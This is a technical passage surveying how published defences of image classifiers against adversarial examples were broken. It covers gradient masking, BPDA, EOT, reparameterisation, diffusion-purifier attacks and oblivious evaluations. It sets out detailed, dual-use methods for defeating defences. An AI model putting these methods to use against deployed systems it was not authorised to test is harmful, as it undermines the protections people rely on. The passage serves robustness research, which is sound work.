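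Ensemble adversarial training has the opposite weakness to gradient masking, because it protects against transferred attacks but does little against direct ones. It trains the network on additional adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training cannot influence. For Inception ResNet v2, the highest error rate that any transferred attack produced fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. The training also made the gradients more useful to an attacker. Direct attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, still worked about as well as on the earlier networks, so the network had almost no robustness to an attacker who had its parameters.

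Even among transferred attacks, a defence's average accuracy can be far higher than its accuracy against the strongest one. In a 2017 competition, teams attacked each other's defences without direct access to them. The winning defence had an average accuracy of 95.3%, but its accuracy was as low as 11.8% against some of the submitted attacks.

When they tried to repair distillation, Papernot and McDaniel called robustness to black-box attacks a "compelling indicator" that gradient masking was absent. They tested their new version with examples from undefended substitutes and from substitutes with the same defence, and found error rates similar to those under direct attack. This rules out the telltale pattern in which transferred examples succeed much more often than direct attacks, but it doesn't rule out masking. A substitute with the same defence may have the same bad gradients, and Tramèr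 and colleagues had found that examples made on a masked network are weak against other networks too. An undefended substitute avoids that problem, but it may resemble the target too little for its examples to transfer.

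## Re-evaluations that repaired the attack's gradients

Defensive distillation failed once Carlini and Wagner fixed the gradients used to attack it. Researchers have since re-evaluated many other published defences in the same way. They work out why the original attack failed, repair it, and rerun it with the same perturbation budget and the same access to the model.

Athalye and colleagues made this a general method in 2018, with a repair for each of their three types of obfuscated gradients.

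### Three faults and their repairs

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because a stage rounds, sorts or otherwise changes in jumps, though numerical errors can also cause them. Suppose a filter g rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the image reaches a classifier f. The filter is flat almost everywhere, like the staircase that defeated CLEVER, so the gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to the image x is zero.

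Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real filter when it computes the classifier's output, and swaps in a smooth stand-in only when it computes the gradient. This filter's output is close to its input, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which changes nothing and has a derivative of 1. The attack then uses

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), taken at u = g(x)

The filter rounds a pixel value of 0.37, for example, to 0.4. The attack computes the gradient of the classifier's loss at 0.4 and, if it is positive, raises the original value by a small step, such as 0.03. After two steps the value is 0.43, and the classifier still receives 0.4. After three it is 0.46, which the filter rounds to 0.5, so the classifier receives a different image. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is slightly inexact.

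The attack must use the stand-in only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and ineffective against another.

Stochastic gradients come from a defence that changes the image or the network at random each time it runs. A gradient computed from one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over many draws:

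∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Here t is the random transformation, E is the average over all its possible values, and t₁ to tₖ are k fresh draws. The attack takes new draws at every step, so it can't settle on a perturbation that works only for a few particular draws.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very deep calculations, such as a filter that improves the image over many passes. By the chain rule, the gradient through the filter is a product of one factor per pass. If every factor is 0.9, a hundred passes multiply the gradient by about 0.00003, and if every factor is 1.1, they multiply it by nearly 14,000.

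Reparameterisation removes the loop from the calculation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing a differentiable function h whose outputs the filter leaves alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z), so f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

The attack then searches over z and needs gradients only through f and h. This works if the filter leaves those images unchanged.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these repairs on defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They examined the nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, leaving out two that offered proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The repaired attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially.

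| Defence | Images | Fault | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
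| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | BPDA | 55% |
| Mądry's adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | PGD | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | Iterative attack | 15% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so here too the gradient is zero. Its designers wrote a special attack for these codes, trained the network with it, and reported 80% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255).

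Their own paper reported that adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network and transferred to theirs cut its accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under direct attack. The direct attack had therefore missed adversarial examples, as had happened with Papernot and colleagues' digit classifiers.

For the repair, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp. The k-th digit of an l-level code is 1 if x > k/l and 0 otherwise, and their stand-in for it was

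min( max(x − k/l, 0), 1 )

which rises steadily once x passes the threshold. They first reproduced the 80% with the original attack, then reduced it to 30% with BPDA. That is worse than the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' training gave without any encoding, probably because the encoded network had trained against an attack too weak to teach it much. An encoded network without adversarial training went from 50% under the designers' attack to 0%.

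PixelDefend uses a generative model of natural images to replace the input with a nearby, more probable image. Its designers reported 46% accuracy and argued that attacking the whole system was impractical because the gradients would vanish and the attack would require too much computation. BPDA avoids both problems by skipping the generative model in the backward pass, and it lowered accuracy to 9%. Athalye and colleagues tested a slightly different version of the defence, because they used a newer generative model for which trained parameters were available.

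The random resizing defence enlarges an image 299 pixels wide to a random width of up to 330, then places it at random on a blank square 331 pixels wide. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers' strongest attack optimised over a small, fixed set of them and reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. The designers called an attack over many more combinations "computationally impossible". EOT needs only a sample of combinations at each step, and it reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the classifier misclassified it ten times out of ten.

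Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off units inside the network. Its designers had tested it only against a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues broke it by fixing a division by numbers close to zero and averaging the gradient over ten random draws.

Defense-GAN resisted attack better. It uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a digit, and gives the classifier the generated picture closest to the input. Finding that picture takes many steps of gradient descent. When the designers ran the Carlini–Wagner attack through all those steps, it fooled their strongest model on fewer than 5% of images. The attack had no limit on the perturbation, and any classifier should fail under that condition, so the attack was clearly flawed.

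Reparameterisation with x = G(z) produced an adversarial digit for every image, with only 1.46 times the distortion needed against an undefended classifier. These digits would have defeated Defense-GAN if its search were perfect, but the actual search moved them to slightly different digits that the classifier labelled correctly. Athalye and colleagues went back to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. Defense-GAN's remaining accuracy therefore depended on errors in its own search, and a better attack might well reduce it.

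Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of adversarial training below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. Cascade adversarial training, a related method with much weaker claims, also roughly matched the accuracy its designers had reported. These results show that the repaired attacks did not defeat every network indiscriminately.

Chuan Guo and colleagues, one of two groups of designers who replied, had proposed the input transformations, including image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images. They answered that quilting might be stronger against an attacker who did not know the exact quilting process. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than white-box robustness. Athalye and colleagues had already assumed an attacker who knew only the distribution of the random draws, not the particular draws.

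Xingjun Ma and colleagues, who had proposed local intrinsic dimensionality, replied that they had never intended it as a defence. It measures how an image's internal representation lies among its neighbours, and they had used it to study and detect adversarial examples. However, they had also tried to evade it and reported that they failed. Leaving it out changes the count from seven of nine to six of eight.

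### Ensemble everything everywhere

By 2024 designers knew about these faults and tested for them. The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, 2024) seemed to pass these tests. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise and shifts in position, contrast and colour, and feeds the copies to one network together. Small classifiers attached to many of the network's layers each score every class, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores.

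Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They also found that attacks on the model made changes a person could interpret. For example, starting from a grey square and targeting a class produced features of that class. Gradient masking seemed unlikely because many robust models behave this way and the attack was evidently optimising something.

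Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe masking anyway. CrossMax works in three steps:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, output the third-highest of the layers' scores.

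Suppose five layers end up scoring "cat" at 0, −1, −2, −5 and −6. The output is −2. Small changes in the layers at −5 and −6 do not affect that output, so its gradient contains no information about them. If the layers' ranking by score changes, the gradient switches to a different layer. An attack therefore makes progress on a few layers at a time and may undo that progress when the ranking changes.

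The randomness adds to the problem. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss across a two-dimensional slice of the images around an input and found many spikes. Fixing the random draws made the surface much smoother but left a large dip in which gradient descent could get stuck. Averaging over draws also helped, though small spikes remained. They also found that the original evaluation code passed a unit test for attacks only 60% of the time, which was a second warning.

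They trained the defence with its designers' public code and attacked it in stages, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
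| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Removing CrossMax made the largest difference of any single change on CIFAR-10. The transfer attack made its examples on the same trained network with a plain average in place of CrossMax, so they did not have to carry over to different parameters. If CrossMax had been the source of real robustness, these examples should have failed on the full defence. They worked better than examples made directly on it, which points to gradient masking.

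The 11.3% came from up to 100 random draws per step and a Carlini–Wagner-style loss instead of cross-entropy. The second attack adjusts its step size automatically and starts with three times the permitted budget before shrinking the perturbation back to 8/255. On its own, it left 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. All these figures come from ten runs on 100 test images, with standard deviations of about two points, so the last two rows of the table are practically the same. The drop from 61.8% is far too large for sampling error to explain.

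### The error in the first re-evaluation

The first version of this re-evaluation, from November 2024, wrongly reported almost no robustness. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and a bug made each round measure the budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. A pixel value of 120 should have stayed between 112 and 128 on the 0–255 scale, but it could reach 128 in the first round, 136 in the second, and full brightness by the seventeenth.

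Fort found the error when he tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of the perturbation. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports perturbations of 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, with a possible maximum of 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. Their corrected version, which gives the figures in the table, also includes a separate evaluation by Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein. Zhang and colleagues now save the final images to disk and check them with a separate program, which would have caught the bug.

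The corrected figure of 13.6% on CIFAR-100 partly vindicated Fort because it is above zero, but it is far below the original 48%. Fort also measured over 20% on CIFAR-100 with his own correctly bounded attack. The two results don't conflict, because he used a stronger model that combined all 54 layers. He called his figure preliminary, and it is only an upper bound.

Fort also objected that some successful attacks may really change what the image shows. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Like the model, the audience mostly classified the attacked picture of a house as a road and the one of the sea as a mountain. If this happened often, counting such images as failures would understate the model's robustness. But two images and a forced choice are weak evidence that it does, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own perturbations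 were interpretable. They conclude that interpretable gradients do not guarantee robustness.

### A smooth front end that resists gradient attacks

CrossMax's sorting and selection steps are an obvious possible cause of its gradient masking. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) found equally severe masking in a network with no such steps. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is differentiable throughout and has a skip connection, which adds its input to its output and normally helps gradients to pass. They froze the classifier and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, at a learning rate of around one millionth.

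On CIFAR-10, the combination labelled 91% of ordinary images correctly, the same as the classifier alone. Its accuracy was 88% under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts, which reduced the classifier alone to 0%. Under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, its accuracy was 75%. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and with several kinds of classifier.

The denoiser had hardly changed the images, so Boytsov and colleagues could treat it as the identity in the backward pass and use the gradient of the classifier alone. This attack reduced accuracy to 0%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 1%. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so running the full set of attacks would have shown that this model was not robust.

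They then removed that safeguard with a system that held three such models and chose one at random for each query, which disrupts an attack that compares the scores of successive queries. In the most extreme case, with classifiers that had some adversarial training, this system scored 90.8% under an expanded AutoAttack for randomised models and 18.2% under an attack that bypassed the front ends. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the time scored 71.1%. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, but anyone can download AutoAttack and run it on one, as Boytsov and colleagues had done before they realised it could fail.

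Randomness alone did not produce the effect, because AutoAttack worked well against random sets of three different classifiers without front ends. Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical errors and found none, but they do not explain how such light training distorts the gradients so badly. Nobody had proposed this system as a defence, but it shows that an evaluator can't rule out masking by checking that every component is differentiable.

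### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion purification revives PixelDefend's idea with a better generative model. DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, first mixes the image with random noise:

x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise should hide the adversarial changes, and the diffusion model should restore a natural picture. A smaller α means more noise, which hides more of both the attack and the image.

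Diffusion-based purification is random and very deep. It has exact gradients, but the usual way of computing them stores the internal results of every denoising step, which takes too much memory, so evaluators used approximations. Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim wrote in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) that most designers treated BPDA as the strongest available attack. DiffPure's designers had used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation. Its accuracy depends on the numerical solver, and *ADBM* (2024) lists later work that found the adjoint attack flawed.

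BPDA is a poor choice against diffusion purifiers because the identity approximates them badly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares the effects of various filters on clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression leave the images nearly unchanged, but diffusion purifiers noticeably alter their structure, so a gradient that ignores the purifier points in the wrong direction.

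Gradient checkpointing gives exact gradients but requires more computation. The attack saves only the image after each denoising step, then works backwards, recalculating the internal results of one step at a time. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) used this method in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* and measured 45.69% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. DiffPure's designers had reported 70.64% with the adjoint method.

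Even checkpointing can go wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined earlier attacks and identified five faults:

- Evaluators averaged over too few random draws, because their code processed the draws one at a time.
- Rounding made the forward and backward calculations use slightly different time steps.
- Some code did not reuse the same random noise on the way back, which matters for purifiers whose guidance depends on that noise.
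- No earlier code followed the gradient through guidance, an extra signal with which some purifiers keep the output close to the input.
- One attack used an approximation of the gradient and implemented it incorrectly.

With these repaired and only ten attack steps, they lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%. The lowest earlier figure they cite under the same test was 62.11%, from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which had already used checkpointing and EOT.

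The result also depends on what counts as a failure, since the same image can get a different label each time the purifier runs. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that a single run understates the risk from an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly. They also objected to EOT because, when only some purifications are vulnerable, the average gradient may not show how to attack those, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues tested both points on 256 CIFAR-10 images, purifying each ten times.

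| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy if one error in ten counts as failure | Accuracy by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffHammer, original code | 22.66% | not measured |
| DiffHammer, repaired gradients | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| AutoAttack, repaired gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% |

Repairing the gradients halved the defence's accuracy under DiffHammer. It also left little reason to prefer DiffHammer's special method to the ordinary attack. Under majority vote, DiffHammer beat the ordinary attack by three images, and on another purifier, GDMP, it did clearly worse, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8% under the ordinary attack.

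The choice of rule matters at least as much as the gradients. The same repaired AutoAttack leaves 39% accuracy under majority vote and 17% under the other rule. Du and colleagues warn that an attack can look too strong if the evaluator stops at the first random draw on which the defence fails. They saved the final images from an earlier attack, which had a reported accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure, and purified each one 50 times. Accuracy rose to 61.57%. Their own attack, also evaluated with 50 purifications per image, left 42.75%. This is fairly close to the majority-vote figure from Kassis and colleagues, although the classifiers and images differed. DiffPure therefore seems to retain some robustness within the norm budget, with roughly 40% accuracy if it can average over several runs.

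MimicDiffusion, a purification defence, generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The gradient of the guidance involves second derivatives, which standard software does not track by default, so the original attack had no meaningful gradient from the label back to the image. When Kassis and colleagues restored this gradient, accuracy fell from a reported 92.67% to 25.78% by majority vote, and to 2.73% when a single error in 128 purifications counted as failure.

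Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, found the same fault in CLIPure, which purifies an image z by gradient descent on a loss ℓ. One step of the purifier, and its derivative, are

z′ = z − η · ∇ℓ(z), with derivative I − η · ∇²ℓ(z)

where η is the step size, I is the identity matrix and ∇²ℓ is the matrix of second derivatives. If the software treats ∇ℓ(z) as a constant, the second term disappears and only I remains. The attack then proceeds as though the purifier did nothing, which is BPDA with the identity as its stand-in, applied by accident. Changing one software setting restores the missing term. The two versions of CLIPure had reported accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10, and both fell to 0%.

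EOT would not have fixed this, because averaging many copies of an incomplete gradient still gives an incomplete gradient.

Wesego and Rooshenas still argue for purification by optimisation, but their results are mixed. The basic version of their purifier scored 88.27% when the attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient, but 71.09% when AutoAttack used the gradient of the full calculation, on 128 images. A version with an added model of adversarial perturbations scored about 87% under both attacks. That version also scored 90.10%, on only 64 images, under a low-frequency attack from Kassis and colleagues that reduced DiffPure to 0%. The low-frequency attack limits how different the image looks instead of using a norm budget, so its success does not show that the original evaluations were wrong within their own threat model.

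Some evaluations still use approximate gradients. *PurSAMERE* (2026) evaluates a new purifier with BPDA because the purifier's steps are hard to differentiate, and *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA because exact gradients are too computationally demanding. An attack that uses exact gradients can still be incomplete. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers that protect AI agents reading web pages as images. Running its exact-gradient attack for longer and with an extra restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 percentage points on a sample of 20 pages.

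### How attackers choose their targets

The attackers chose nearly all of these defences themselves. Athalye and colleagues limited their choice by taking every eligible paper from one conference, so seven out of nine is a fair rate for that group. The later studies each took a single defence or family of defences, often one with unusually strong claims. An attacker who fails to break a defence also has less reason to publish, so the share of all defences that would fail can't be estimated from the published breaks.

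Each repair also had to suit the particular defence. The stand-in for thermometer encoding is useless against CrossMax, and the identity function works for Boytsov and colleagues' denoiser but not for a diffusion purifier. Zhang and colleagues broke Ensemble everything everywhere with existing techniques, but they had to work out which part of the defence to remove.

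## Tests in which the final network was never attacked

The defences in the last section weakened attacks by making their gradients unreliable, but an attack can also fail because its gradients come from the wrong network. This can happen when a designer generates adversarial examples on an ordinary network (the base network) and then tests a retrained or extended version of it on those same examples. The final network may score well only because nobody has computed an attack against it.

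A small example shows how replaying attacks made against the base network can miss a weakness in the final one. Suppose an image has two values, a and b, both equal to 0.5, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.2. The base network classifies the image as "cat" when its score, a + b − 0.8, is positive. The score starts at 0.2, and lowering both values to 0.3 brings it to −0.2, so the attack succeeds. After retraining, the final network uses the same rule with the score b − a + 0.2. This score is 0.2 for both the original image and the attacked one, because lowering both values equally leaves their difference the same. The final network therefore looks immune in a replay test. But raising a to 0.7 and lowering b to 0.3 brings its score to −0.2, so it is exactly as easy to fool as the base network was.

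A longer or better attack on the base network would not show whether the final network is robust. Uesato and colleagues point out that even a perfect search for one network's adversarial examples may find none that fool another network, including one that shares some of its parameters. On transferred examples, a network with no robustness can therefore score anywhere from zero to its ordinary accuracy.

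### An extra class for adversarial examples

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to put adversarial examples in a class of their own. For a classifier with N ordinary classes, the procedure is:

1. Train a base network on the ordinary images.
2. Attack the base network to make an adversarial example from each training image.
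3. Give all of these examples the new label N + 1.
4. Train a new network on the ordinary images and the adversarial examples together.

For handwritten digits N is 10, so the new network has an eleventh class, and it rejects any image that it puts there.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this defence on MNIST, using their own attack in step 2. They first ran a replay test, in which they made adversarial examples from the test images on the base network and gave them to the new one. The new network rejected 98.5% of them and labelled half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% were misclassified. After training on examples made to produce any wrong label, the network could also use the extra class to detect examples made to produce a particular one.

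A direct attack on the new network succeeded every time. The mean L2 distance from the original image was 2.26, only about 10% more than the 2.05 on the base network. The attack needed no special design, because the extra class has a logit like any other and the attack already has to make the target class outscore all the others. If the network labels an image as a 3, it has not labelled it "adversarial".

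The attack with limited knowledge used two networks with the extra class, each trained on half of the training data. Examples made by attacking one network were tested on the other, where they succeeded 98% of the time at a mean distance of 5.3. The distance is larger mostly because the examples had to transfer, since the same procedure with two undefended networks also succeeded 98% of the time, at a distance of 5.1.

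Adversarial examples made on the attacker's copy worked against the deployed network, but those made on the base network didn't. The copy had been through the same retraining as the deployed network, so the attack on it had to get past the extra class. An attacker doesn't need the deployed parameters if the attack takes the defence into account.

Besides replaying examples, Grosse and colleagues attacked the retrained network directly, but only with FGSM and with the pixel-choosing attack that others had used on defensive distillation. On digits, FGSM examples with a budget of 0.2 or more fooled it less than 0.1% of the time, and the pixel-choosing attack fooled it 16.22% of the time. They also made examples on a substitute network with its own extra class, and about 6.7% of those from the pixel-choosing attack succeeded. Their tests included the right network, but the attacks were too weak.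 There was a sign of this in one of their results, where a network that had learned the extra class from FGSM examples alone misclassified 90.37% of the examples from the pixel-choosing attack. In a footnote, they concede that optimisation-based attacks defeat the defence, but add that these attacks take more computation.

The defence failed even the replay test on CIFAR-10, a dataset its designers had made no claims about. It had to reject 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of the replayed examples.

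### Blurring and denoising the input

A designer can also leave the classifier F unchanged and put a new stage in front of it. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016), Xin Li and Fuxin Li tried mean blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. This raised accuracy on adversarial images from almost 0% to 73.0%.

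Carlini and Wagner first tested the blur on adversarial examples they had made against the network F alone. About 80% of the low-confidence examples, which only just reach the wrong label, stopped working. High-confidence examples could survive blurring but needed about three times as much distortion. They then attacked the complete system, F(blur(x)), and the mean distortion needed was no greater than for F alone.

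An attacker can compute exact gradients through the blur, because averaging nine pixels is the same as applying a convolutional layer whose nine weights are all 1/9. The complete system is therefore an ordinary network with one more layer. If a perturbation alternates between +0.03 and −0.03 like a chessboard, each 3 × 3 block contains five changes of one sign and four of the other, so blurring shrinks the perturbation to a ninth of its size. A perturbation that raises a whole area by 0.03 passes through the blur at full strength, except at the edges. Nothing in an attack on F alone favours such smooth changes, but an attack on F(blur(x)) follows a gradient that is itself blurred, which does favour them.

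The same thing happened with more sophisticated preprocessing stages. Two papers at the 2018 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) claimed white-box robustness on ImageNet for defences that cleaned the image before an ordinary classifier labelled it.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a network to remove adversarial noise. They found that a denoiser trained to restore the original pixels left small errors, which grew as they passed through the classifier's layers. Their main version therefore minimised

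‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖

where x is the original image, x̂ is the cleaned version of the attacked image and f gives the classifier's logits. With a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy on their "white-box" test images was 14.5% without a denoiser, 20.0% with the pixel-matching denoiser and 75.2% with this one. On ordinary images it was 76.2%. But they had made all the test examples by attacking classifiers without the denoiser. A footnote in the paper acknowledges that, in Carlini and Wagner's terms, these attacks are oblivious.

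The other defence, Pixel Deflection, was introduced by Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*. It replaced about a hundred randomly chosen pixels, mostly in the background, with others from nearby and then smoothed the result. On images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly, the defence, with a majority vote over ten runs, raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 4.8% to 98.0%. Prakash, Moran and colleagues chose a non-differentiable filter because an attacker could follow gradients through a differentiable one, but they tested it with attacks that did not take it into account. They also left out PGD, saying that it did not scale well to large images.

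In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran PGD on both complete systems, using the designers' code and trained models. With a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0% for both. The attack also produced a chosen wrong label for 97% of images with Pixel Deflection and 100% with the guided denoiser. For Pixel Deflection, an image counted as a success only if the system gave the chosen label in nine runs out of ten.

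Pixel Deflection's replacement step has no useful gradient, so the attack on it required BPDA. The guided denoiser is differentiable and has no randomness, and ordinary PGD broke it as soon as the attack included the denoiser. This makes it the clearest example of a defence whose final network was never attacked in the original tests. Uesato and colleagues had already reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 75%, measured on examples made against the undefended classifier, to 0% with a perturbation budget of only 2/255.

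### When a denoiser makes the attack easier

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, encountered this problem more than three years before the CVPR defences. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to turn adversarial digits back into the originals. One small classifier misclassified practically all of its adversarial examples before cleaning and 2.3% afterwards. The autoencoder also worked well on adversarial examples made for classifiers that were not used in its training.

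They then attacked the autoencoder and the classifier as one network. The attack succeeded with smaller changes than the classifier alone had required. By their measure, average distortion fell from 0.084 to 0.049 for the small classifier, and from 0.095 to 0.038 for a convolutional one. They suggested that the autoencoder may have learned to restore pixels without any knowledge of the classification task, and so had weaknesses of its own. The comparison is fair only if their attack came equally close to the smallest possible change in both cases, which they could not check. All their measurements were on handwritten digits.

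Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, found the same effect on CIFAR-10 with classifiers that adversarial training had already made robust. They placed several denoisers in front of these classifiers and attacked each complete system with perturbations of up to 8/255. The figures below are for a classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. The last two rows show the repaired versions.

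| Stage in front of the classifier | Ordinary images | PGD on the complete system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38% | 43.29% |
| Guided denoiser | 82.64% | 7.86% |
| APE-G, another denoiser | 82.54% | 27.35% |
| Denoiser trained against attacks on the complete system | 83.65% | 41.65% |
| The same, with a classifier that also kept learning during training | 82.45% | 43.89% |

The guided denoiser reduced the classifier's robust accuracy by more than four fifths. Zhou and colleagues measured the perturbation before and after a denoiser, adding up the changes to all the values. The attacked images were at an average distance of 7.51 from the originals before denoising and 18.68 after it. The denoiser had more than doubled the perturbation instead of removing it, so the classifier received a much larger change than the attacker was allowed to make.

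They blamed the training examples. A designer usually trains a denoiser P on images that fool the classifier T alone:

choose x′ within the budget so that T(x′) is wrong

These images stay the same throughout training, however P changes. Zhou and colleagues instead used images that fool the two together:

choose x′ within the budget so that T(P(x′)) is wrong

They retrained the guided denoiser and APE-G on such images without changing the loss functions. Robust accuracy improved considerably but remained below that of the classifier alone. Their own method came closer by generating new examples as the denoiser changed and adding a loss term that penalises wrong answers from the complete system.

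By attacking the complete system during training, that method recovers nearly all the robustness that a denoiser normally removes, as the table shows. The version in the last row is 0.6 points better than having no denoiser, which is too little to count as a benefit. Under AutoAttack, on the classifier used to train the denoisers, accuracy was 44.10% with no denoiser, 17.36% with the guided denoiser and 43.25% with the new method.

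Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, saw something similar in defences combined with adversarial training. Many were less robust than adversarial training alone, which the paper attributes to training attacks that did not reliably find adversarial examples.

### The dispute over oblivious attackers

Designers have reasons to test a defence against attackers who don't know about it. Liao and colleagues argued that white-box attacks are less likely in practical systems, so protection against black-box attacks is more desirable. Their denoiser was the winning defence in the 2017 competition, where it faced 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label and 65 that aimed for a particular one. Even Uesato and colleagues credited it with progress against attackers who have no access to the model and don't know which defence it uses.

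Oblivious tests are also easy to run, because the examples already exist or a standard attack can make them. They can still expose a weak defence. Carlini and Wagner studied ten detection methods and found that six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who was unaware of the detector.

Athalye and Carlini replied that security against oblivious attacks is "not useful". Many published schemes already have it, so showing that another one does can't distinguish a strong defence from a weak one. Mean blur largely passed this test on low-confidence examples but added no robustness.

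Part of the disagreement comes from assuming that an attacker who lacks the parameters also doesn't know the method. If real attackers seldom have the parameters, that is a good reason to test with a substitute that includes the defence, since they may still know how the defence works, particularly after its designers have published the code.

An oblivious test estimates how often attackers will succeed if they reuse old examples or run a standard attack on a public classifier, as some will. For Grosse's network on MNIST, the estimate is under 1%. It holds only while attackers behave that way, and it is almost no guide to robust accuracy. Replaying the old examples against the retrained network shows that about 0.75% of the test images have an adversarial version, but it doesn't establish whether the other 99.25% do.

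A poor score is more informative, because every replayed example that works is a real failure of the final network. Uesato and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier protected by JPEG compression on high-confidence adversarial examples made without the compression, with a perturbation budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy was 15%, so robust accuracy at that budget could be no higher. A gradient-free attack on the complete system lowered this upper bound to 0%.

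Designers now rarely stop at oblivious tests. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They advise evaluators to attack the whole defence, including any preprocessing if at all possible. But older claims based on oblivious tests still circulate. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes the guided denoiser as improving robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks, although the white-box figures behind that claim came from attacks that left out the denoiser.

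## Tests that leave the detector out of the attack

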